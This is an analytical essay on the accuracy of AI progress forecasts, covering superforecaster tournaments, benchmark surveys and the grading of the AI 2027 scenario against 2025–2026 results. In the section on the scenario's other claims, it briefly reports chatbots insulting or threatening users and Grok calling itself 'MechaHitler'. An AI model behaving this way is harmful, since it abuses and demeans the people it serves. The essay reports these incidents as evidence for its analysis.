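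Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and reported 42 points for each. *Premieră mondială* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper *Jurnalul*, says that the organizers graded the two Chinese entries, while AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the four in Das's test. Das's scores are weaker evidence because an AI grader can accept a flawed proof. For the Chinese entries, *The Straits Times* quotes the companies rather than the organizers.

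Christiano gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem by his deadline. It did not, but if the official grading was as the companies describe, it did so at the next contest. Despite the surprise over the gold medal, the best AI scores rose by the value of one problem each year, from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and a reported 42 in 2026. This looks more like the steady progress Christiano expected than a sudden leap, although it came sooner than he expected. Yudkowsky could point to the change of method between 2024 and 2025, when general language models overtook a system built only for mathematics. Three contests with different problems can't show which description is better.

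## Expert and superforecaster predictions of AI benchmark scores

The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal also asked about benchmark scores. A smaller contest had already shown how badly professional forecasters could do on such questions. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley whose research group had released the MATH benchmark, started that contest in August 2021 on the forecasting site Hypermind.

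### Steinhardt's contest

Participants predicted the highest score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a test of recognizing actions in videos, and a test of classifying pictures that someone had altered to fool the program. Participants gave a probability distribution for each answer, so Steinhardt could check whether a result fell inside the range they thought likely and how far it was from their middle estimate.

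| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. Well-calibrated forecasters would have had only about a 5% chance of missing on two or more of the four questions, if the questions were independent. The forecasters overestimated progress only on the altered pictures. This worried Steinhardt because it suggested that AI's capabilities were improving faster than its robustness.

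The MATH score came from Minerva, which Google announced on June 30, the day the question closed. The previous best was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Even so, the forecasters had greatly underestimated the pace of progress. They had not expected MATH scores to reach 52% until June 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high.

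One possible explanation is that the forecasters didn't try very hard. The prize money averaged about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought a wider distribution might have covered the actual MMLU result, but he was 90% sure the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the best MATH score in 2026 without any limit on the distribution. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that it would be higher than the score Minerva reached in 2022.

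Extending a trend wouldn't necessarily have improved forecasts. When MATH's creators released it in 2021, they wrote that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if this continued. They were partly right, because size explains little of the gain made by Google's Minerva. Growing the model from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters added only about 7 points, while having it write many solutions to each problem and choose the most common answer added almost 17. Google had also trained it on more mathematical text and prompted it to reason step by step. These improvements were already available or easy to make, and they arrived within about a year.

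One reader suggested a better base rate, the speed at which scores had risen on other benchmarks just after release. For example, the best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That history would have justified a much wider range for MATH.

### Steinhardt's own forecasts

Steinhardt thought that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters, but few had written down predictions he could check. So in July 2022 he spent an hour with his research group making forecasts for June 2023, and published the reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*.

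For MATH, he calculated that the best score had risen 2.9 points a month since March 2021, a trend that would take it to 85% by June 2023. He expected a slowdown, because benchmark scores often jump at first and then rise more gradually. At 60% of the earlier rate, the score would reach 71%. He then listed improvements researchers could still make, such as a better way of choosing among the model's solutions, and estimated that they would add about 21 points, which also led to 71%.

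Steinhardt counted six leading language models since the start of 2019. At that rate, a year would pass without a new one about 18% of the time. He put the chance of no significant progress on MATH at 12%. He then raised his median forecast to 73%, because he had underestimated progress before and the Metaculus median was 74%.

| Forecast in July 2022 for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend with no slowdown | 85% | 89% |
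| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Hypermind's median | 64% | 72.5% |
| Best score in June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt's median forecasts were off by about 3 points on MATH and 4 on MMLU. The unadjusted trend was off by 15 points on MATH, where it depended on one very large jump. On MMLU, where scores had risen more steadily, it was off by less than 3 points, which was slightly better than his forecast.

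In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had foreseen most sources of improvement on MATH, but had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data. He also hadn't considered that a new model could have less specialized mathematics training than Minerva, which is what happened. For MMLU, he had correctly assumed that most of the gain would come from larger general-purpose models.

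The research behind the 69.6% score also included a better method of picking solutions, which would have added about 10 points. Steinhardt excluded it because it had used training data that the rules didn't allow, a decision that favored his own forecast. He had acknowledged beforehand that it was "a bit sketchy" for him to both make the forecasts and settle them.

Like Caplan, MMLU forecasters without inside information were partly guessing what a finished but secret model could do, because OpenAI had GPT-4 months before the public did. One Hypermind participant said he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's result.

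### Which forecasters did best

Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd first, slightly above himself, followed by the AI experts from the 2022 tournament, its superforecasters, and the Hypermind forecasters. He used only two benchmarks. The tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so he judged its participants by comparing their 2024 forecasts with newer Metaculus forecasts for the same year, which might themselves have been wrong.

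Other evidence about Metaculus is less favorable. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, cites a March 2023 analysis in which the site's Brier score was worse on a set of AI questions than on its questions overall. It also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak and inconclusive signs of a bias toward expecting faster progress. The underestimates of 2021 and 2022 may therefore not reflect a lasting bias.

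*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published in April 2026, concludes from Steinhardt's work that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. But Steinhardt's comparison can't show that the same researchers got better. His impression of experts in the first year came from hallway conversations, while the second-year forecasts were formal predictions by people who had chosen to make them. He thought that the extra effort and self-selection could explain much of the difference.

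### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. Its 169 participants included experts with relevant publications or work experience, and superforecasters who had earned their records on questions about the next two years or so.

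Participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams and then submitted final answers. The organizers paid for accuracy on questions with checkable answers, for arguments that persuaded others, and for correctly predicting what other participants would say. They hoped the last two would help indicate the quality of answers to questions that nobody can check for decades.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on each of four measures of AI progress. One of the four, QuALITY, is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text.

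| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought these outcomes unlikely, but the experts gave each one two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. The real figure is much lower, because better general-purpose models raised scores on several tests at once. The experts weren't especially bold either, since their Olympiad forecast was close to Christiano's 8%.

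In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time the forecasts were due. Steinhardt thought the superforecasters had missed the announcement and that some experts had simply heard about it in time. By the second round, at least one participant was citing his contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. The superforecasters' revised estimates were higher but still too low.

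They also underestimated spending. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. In 2023 Alexander pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that GPT-4 had already cost $63 million, according to a leak.

In an explanation that Alexander quoted at length, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, wrote that many of the others suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Someone who followed AI through headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with human-level AI always predicted to be about 30 years away. Other superforecasters remembered that the internet had added less to economic growth than its enthusiasts predicted. These memories were a poor guide to benchmark scores, as Caplan's base rate for new technologies was to his exam bet.

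McCluskey also doubted the experts' expertise. He saw only part of the tournament but noticed nobody with substantial experience in machine learning. The organizers had trouble recruiting, and a commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The experts were therefore a small, self-selected sample, and their advantage on AI questions may not extend to AI researchers in general.

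### Accuracy across all 38 questions

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on the AI questions, but across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and these experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

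Climate technology accounts for part of this. Participants expected green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, to become much cheaper by 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual total was about 0.01 million.

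The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in climate technology. This is evidence that careful generalists don't always underestimate new technology. Part of the difference may be that a software company can release a better model to everyone at once, while a carbon-capture company has to build plants. The household robot and the self-driving car in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet also arrived more slowly than the mathematics milestones. But two climate measures and four AI measures are too few to establish a general rule.

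The typical individual in each group did no better than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. On such questions, detailed reasoning can easily lead a person to expect something unusual, and each unnecessary adjustment reduces accuracy.

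The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat trend extension.

The tournament comparison is good evidence for using a trend as a starting point, but it doesn't show that the same rule is best for AI. It covers questions about bioweapons and nuclear weapons as well as benchmarks. A no-change rule would have failed badly on MATH, where the best score rose by almost 20 points in the year after Minerva. A trend rule requires someone to choose the trend, and Steinhardt's calculation shows that a line drawn through one large jump can be far off. The rule did better in the tournament partly because a persuasive story couldn't change its forecasts.

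### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament was mainly meant to study catastrophes, and the two groups disagreed widely about them. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. They differed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. Few people changed their minds during the months of discussion. When the institute contacted some participants again in May 2023, after GPT-4 had come out, most kept their forecasts.

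The institute sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. If the more accurate forecasters had leaned toward one view of these risks, outsiders would have had a reason to favor it. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

There are several likely reasons. Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, so a person could score well by forecasting hydrogen prices accurately while knowing little about language models. Participants were also so close in accuracy that luck must have decided many of their rankings. And the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on shorter-run indicators, so the results on those couldn't show much about which group to trust on other questions.

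The dispute was only partly about how fast AI would improve. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI rose from 0.38% to 1%. A superforecaster could therefore accept that every benchmark forecast had been too low and still consider extinction very unlikely. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases, which suggests that many answers reflected a general view of how dangerous the world is.

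Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to 20–25% after reading the tournament's first results in 2023. He thought the participants' records gave him some reason to defer to them, but McCluskey's account of their arguments made him reluctant to go further. The benchmark scores have since weakened the case for deferring to superforecasters about the speed of AI progress, but they provide much less evidence about whether fast progress would be fatal.

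The 2026 review recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with accuracy tracked by type of forecaster, to show whose longer-range forecasts deserve more weight. These would give a larger and more relevant sample than four benchmarks. But their use for long-run questions depends on a link between short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts, and an analysis of the 2022 tournament found no such link.

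The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, so the question can count much more against the superforecasters than for them.

### The expert panel

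The institute has since set up a panel of experts that it surveys repeatedly about AI. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, it wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If so, publishing the errors in the 2022 forecasts has not been enough to correct this tendency.

The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's views on AGI. The median forecast was an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In 2022, by contrast, the superforecasters gave a later date than the experts on a related question, expecting an AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test (a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation) in 2060 rather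 than 2045.

The panel defines AGI strictly, as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A panelist could therefore raise every benchmark forecast but barely change their AGI date, if they think exam scores are weak evidence of whether a system can do all of those jobs.

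## Short-timeline forecasters' predictions for 2025

The typical expert and superforecaster in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI benchmark scores and thought human-level AI was decades away. Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, AI Digest, a website that publishes guides to AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from a different group of 421 people, most of whom expected human-level AI much sooner (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so early and late respondents had different evidence.

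Epoch AI analyzed the answers to AI Digest's survey after the year ended. AI Digest had recruited most respondents through X and its own newsletter. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected "High Level Machine Intelligence", which AI Digest defined as AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, in 2030 or earlier. Nine in ten expected it in 2040 or earlier. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly for humanity. Such views are common among people who work on AI safety and much rarer elsewhere.

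### Benchmark scores, revenue and public concern

Respondents forecast the best score on five benchmarks:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning tasks. A score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a strong human solution. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own, created it.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems taken from real projects.
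- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- OSWorld has more than 350 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.
- FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

They also forecast AI companies' annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) and the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

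| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Result for end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as top problem | 0.38–0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

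The benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those from Steinhardt's 2021 contest. Two were nearly exact, and the others included some that were too high and some that were too low, so these forecasters showed no consistent bias toward fast or slow progress on benchmarks.

The combined median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was less impressive than it looks, because it fell between an early median that was too low and a late one that was too high. The median forecast before o3 was about 30 points too low, and the median afterward was about 10 points too high. OpenAI had reported that o3 scored 24%, up from the previous best of 2%, so the best score in December 2024 was already higher than the early respondents' median forecast for December 2025. Late respondents had extended a line through one large jump, as in Steinhardt's unadjusted trend for MATH. They had also started from too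 high a number, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own testing and o3 scored closer to 19% in Epoch AI's tests.

The Epoch AI analyst who reviewed the survey made a similar mistake. In May 2025 he expected the best FrontierMath score to pass 50% comfortably, and he thought a forecast of 75% was reasonable because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. But the difficulty levels didn't neatly separate the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

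Cybench was the largest miss. Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two common errors in their explanations. Some said the tasks were hard without looking at how fast scores had been rising. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that hacks well attracts scrutiny. But Anthropic published a score of 82% for Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks it attempted. The survey's starting point was also too low. AI Digest told respondents it was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1.

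Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. They had argued that the tasks suited reasoning models, that companies worked hard to raise scores on this benchmark, and that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI agreed with all three arguments and was puzzled that the score stopped near 81%. It doubted that defective problems were the cause because it estimated an error rate of 5–10%. However, a February 2026 OpenAI audit found defects in a larger share of the benchmark.

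The OSWorld and RE-Bench results are inexact. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores from 2024 and 2025 come from partly different tests. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Anthropic's or OpenAI's best models might have scored higher. A few respondents had forecast scores above 1.82, the average theoretical maximum for the seven tasks.

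About 110 to 150 people per question also gave an 80% credible interval. The share of intervals that contained the result ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified and averaged about 81% across the five benchmarks. That average is close to the ideal 80%, but all the intervals on a question are scored against the same result, so the five benchmarks provide only five tests. On revenue, 58% of the intervals contained the result.

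### Why they underestimated revenue

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. Epoch AI considered whether respondents had mistaken annualized revenue for the year's total, which is smaller when a company is growing. Of the 33 explanations respondents gave, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to the full year, while the rest were vague. Anyone who simply multiplied the survey's starting figure would have got an annualized forecast even if they had made this mistake.

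The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion, which accounts for a factor of about 1.36 in the error. The remaining factor of about 1.4 came from growth, since the median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth and revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Epoch AI thought growth was the main reason for the error, but on these figures the old baseline mattered almost as much.

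Respondents also underused OpenAI's full-year revenue projection of $11.6 billion for 2025, which implied a higher annualized figure by December. A forecast of $16 billion in combined revenue therefore left little room for Anthropic to grow quickly.

By contrast, they overestimated public concern. A forecast of 2% would have put technology level with crime and education in Gallup's April 2025 poll. Most respondents probably picked a round number without thinking hard about it. The few who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and fear of AI to make it a leading issue, which hadn't happened by the end of the year.

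### OpenAI's risk ratings

Under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. Respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025. The last column shows how their median forecasts scored.

| Area | Change | Median probability | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
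| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, so that question could not be resolved. The average Brier score on the other three is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Without the weapons question, the average would be 0.14. In mid-2025, AI Digest expected to void that question too, because OpenAI had changed how it rated weapons risks.

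A model could reach "high" on weapons either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training in a relevant subject. Many respondents argued that the first was hard, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they overlooked how much models might help beginners with known threats, and in Epoch AI's view GPT-5.2 met the second condition. Since OpenAI rates its own models, respondents were also forecasting what the company would be willing to announce.

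### Shorter and longer timelines

People who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they weren't more accurate. Their average accuracy score on the five benchmarks was −0.014, against 0.059 for people who expected it later, on a leaderboard where scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

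The survey included few skeptics, so the comparison is weak evidence about them. Nine in ten respondents gave dates of 2040 or earlier, so most people in the "longer" group differed from the "shorter" group by only a few years. Epoch AI also mentions Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades, largely because he doubts that benchmark scores measure how close AGI is. Eli Lifland, who had taken part in Steinhardt's contest, gives benchmark scores more weight.

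Lifland now works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. He decided how the survey's questions resolved and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, among 413 forecasters, his colleagues Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo ranked eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3. All three did well on Cybench and on public concern, where they expected less change than the median respondent. Their worst forecasts were too bullish, on SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and on RE-Bench for the other two.

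If people who expected human-level machine intelligence in 2028 and people who expected it in 2035 forecast the benchmarks equally well, the benchmark results can't show which date is right. The comparison between the two groups therefore undermines what Lifland suggested would be a naive reading, that the world is on track for human-level machine intelligence in 2030, the median date, because the median respondent was about right on benchmarks.

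### Ajeya Cotra's scores

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasting for years, finished third on the leaderboard. She filled in the survey on December 13, 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3, and later reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 exceeded her assumptions within days. Her forecasts for OpenAI's risk ratings were reasonable, and she expected somewhat more public concern about AI than there was.

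She forecast $17 billion of annualized revenue, and the result was about $30.5 billion. She first explained that she had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, which came out very close to $17 billion. She then realized that this didn't excuse her, because she had almost certainly reached her answer by multiplying the survey's starting figure. If the true starting figure was about $6.4 billion, the same multiple would have given about $24 billion, still too low but much closer.

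Cotra noted that AI forecasters are usually accused of underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating AI's usefulness, and that she had made the opposite errors. Revenue is an incomplete measure of usefulness, but customers were paying far more than she had expected, though she was among the most accurate forecasters in a very bullish group.

### How the AI 2027 scenario was graded

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Lifland, Larsen, Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates programming in early 2027, uses AI to speed up its own research, and has superintelligence by the end of that year. It also gives dated figures for benchmark scores, revenue, company valuations and computing power.

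AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) scores the parts of the scenario set in 2025 using a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. For a milestone that has already happened, the multiplier is roughly the time the scenario allowed divided by the time it actually took.

Company valuation is a simple example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025. The scenario has the leading company reaching $500 billion in June, two to three months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months. The pace multiplier is therefore between a third and a half, and the group used 44%.

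The group then sorted 15 such predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. It summarized this as roughly 65%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the group chose not to score them individually because seven of the 15 were about computing power, where growth had mostly kept pace.

The categories differed a lot:

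- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario.
- **Software benchmarks.** In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score reaches 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, from Opus 4.1, so Kokotajlo and Lifland had made the same mistake as the survey's respondents, only larger.
- **Research speed-up.** AI was accelerating AI research much less than the scenario said, with a multiplier of only 17%.

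The group had revised its estimate of the starting point, which affects the 17% figure. In an example with invented numbers, a scenario has researchers start at 1.3 times the speed they would work without AI and reach 1.6 times within a year. Later evidence shows that the true starting value was 1.05 and that the speed-up has now reached 1.35. It has grown by 0.3, as forecast, but on the scenario's line it has moved only from 1.3 to 1.35, or 17% of the way. In a reply to an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo said that something like this had happened, and that the line had a similar slope but started lower.

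That makes the 17% less damaging to the scenario, but the lower starting point is still an error. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, and in the best-known evidence from 2025, a METR trial, AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Anthropic's technical staff, however, reported in a survey that AI made them about twice as fast at coding. The group thought the effect on research as a whole was much smaller, because researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

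If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, events it places in January 2027, 21 months after its publication, would instead take about 32 months (21 divided by 0.65) and arrive in December 2027. Events it places at the end of 2027 would arrive in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The error in the time-horizon graph

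One of the predictions, about METR's time horizon, has two scores. METR defines an AI model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a given success rate. *AI 2027* came with a graph of how the horizon would grow at an 80% success rate, and with a computer model that generates many possible growth paths, some faster and some slower.

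The graph contained an error, and its curve rose faster than a typical model path that reaches a superhuman programmer in March 2027, the date in the story. Real progress has a multiplier of 0.66 against that curve and 1.04 against the path the model actually generates. The second figure would mean that real progress is slightly ahead of the model's path.

The right figure for judging the underlying model is 1.04, but public forecasts should be scored with 0.66, because the published graph was the forecast that readers could check. Forecasters can correct a misprinted number, but a correction made after the results come in can't earn full credit. The AI Futures Project reported both figures and said that its newer model would have given one in between.

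### The story's other claims

The group thought most of the scenario's descriptive claims were on schedule. In the mid-2025 chapter, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but few people use them, while specialized coding agents begin to change programmers' work. The group cited ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025 with a demonstration of booking a trip, and Claude Code, which was earning more than $500 million a year within months.

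Some of these claims were easy. The group admitted, for example, that a passage about how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when it published the scenario. It also conceded some misses. In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the group estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. One reader asked how the group could grade a lead without naming the leader. The scenario also included no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots insulted or threatened users without prompting, but in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The group wasn't sure whether that counted, because users had partly provoked it.

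### The 2026 revisions

In a later update in 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them, and took 75% as its working figure. At that pace, AI would become good enough in mid-2027 that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than the AI.

Part of the rise from 65% to 75% comes from changes to the set of predictions. The group dropped the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, which had scored badly, and for late-2025 computing power, which had mostly scored well. It also graded the research speed-up from public models separately from the speed-up companies get from their internal models. The rise therefore isn't a clean measure of AI progress getting faster.

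Revenue and valuation improved relative to the scenario. In the discussion at Second Thoughts, Lifland wrote that revenue had moved further ahead and that valuations were close to the $1 trillion the scenario had for April 2026. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

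The group said its biggest error was on public concern, since Gallup's figure hadn't moved, and wondered whether it had chosen a bad measure. The research speed-up still lagged. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast. The evidence ranged from 1.04 times, which he treated as a lower bound, to the four times that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026, so any multiplier based on it varies just as widely.

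The scenario's mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", did worse than the chapter before it. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and puts a high priority on acquiring computing power, but the group saw no sign that this had happened. The scenario's estimate that Chinese models would trail American ones by about six months was close to the seven months that Epoch AI's index suggested.

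### Can the group grade itself?

The obvious objection is that Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote the scenario, chose the measures and graded the results themselves. They published a spreadsheet of their estimates, so others can check the arithmetic, but their choice of measures is harder to check.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, found that every prediction timed for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and judged progress to be about a month behind. A one-month delay after five months is about 80% of the predicted pace. The post noted that these predictions were the easiest to verify.

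The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 claims from the scenario. In spring 2026 its creator, who has no connection with the AI Futures Project, rated 27 of them as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. He also wrote that most of the scenario's capability predictions were running late, which is hard to reconcile with rating only four claims as behind. He presumably rated many of the late predictions as "emerging", which avoids counting them as failures.

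His clearest finding was that security risks had arrived sooner than in the scenario. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself, which an AI in the scenario does in early 2027. The tracker isn't fully independent, because its creator uses the AI Futures Project's own grades as one of his reference points and says he wants to create a sense of urgency.

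### What the near-term results can't test

Even honest grades may provide little evidence about the most important claims in *AI 2027*. One reader of *Second Thoughts* described the scenario as two stories, one in which AI keeps improving roughly as it has been and one in which it suddenly takes over most office work. The first could come true without making the second any more likely.

The essay also argued that people who expect an explosion of progress and people who expect a slower, messier path don't differ much in their predictions until AI is far more capable than it is now. Lifland replied that this went too far, and that careful observers would see useful evidence earlier. He worried that people wouldn't change their minds because there might be no single obvious sign.

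Each side is partly right. Both camps could have expected much of what the scenario's 2025 chapter got right, so those results, like the shorter-run questions in the 2022 tournament, don't help decide between them. The research speed-up could, because the intelligence explosion depends on it and skeptics expect the speed-up to stall. But this measure has the worst data, and it is the one on which the scenario was furthest behind.

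Dividing by a multiplier of 0.65 or 0.75 moves each predicted event to a later date but never removes one from the forecast. The group does consider whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it decides this by judgment before calculating the multiplier. If AI automated programming and then got stuck on the rest of research, progress would look slower but still on track until that point. In February 2026 the group said it would probably still be hard at the end of the year to be confident whether the explosion would begin in 2027.

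In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story made by a similar method. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, called its predictions "frighteningly accurate" and interviewed him about what he got right and wrong. For example, AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. Predicting five years ahead is a much harder test than predicting nine months ahead, but Collier gave a general judgment, not a score. The 2021 story also ended before the kind of explosion that *AI 2027* describes, so its accuracy can't show whether the method works for predicting one.

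### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey in January 2026, asking about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up programmers. The questions run to December 31, so none of the year-end forecasts has a final score. One question is how long METR's time horizon takes to double. On the Manifold market that copied it, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders in March gave a 53% chance that it would take less than four months and a 5% chance that it would take more than seven.

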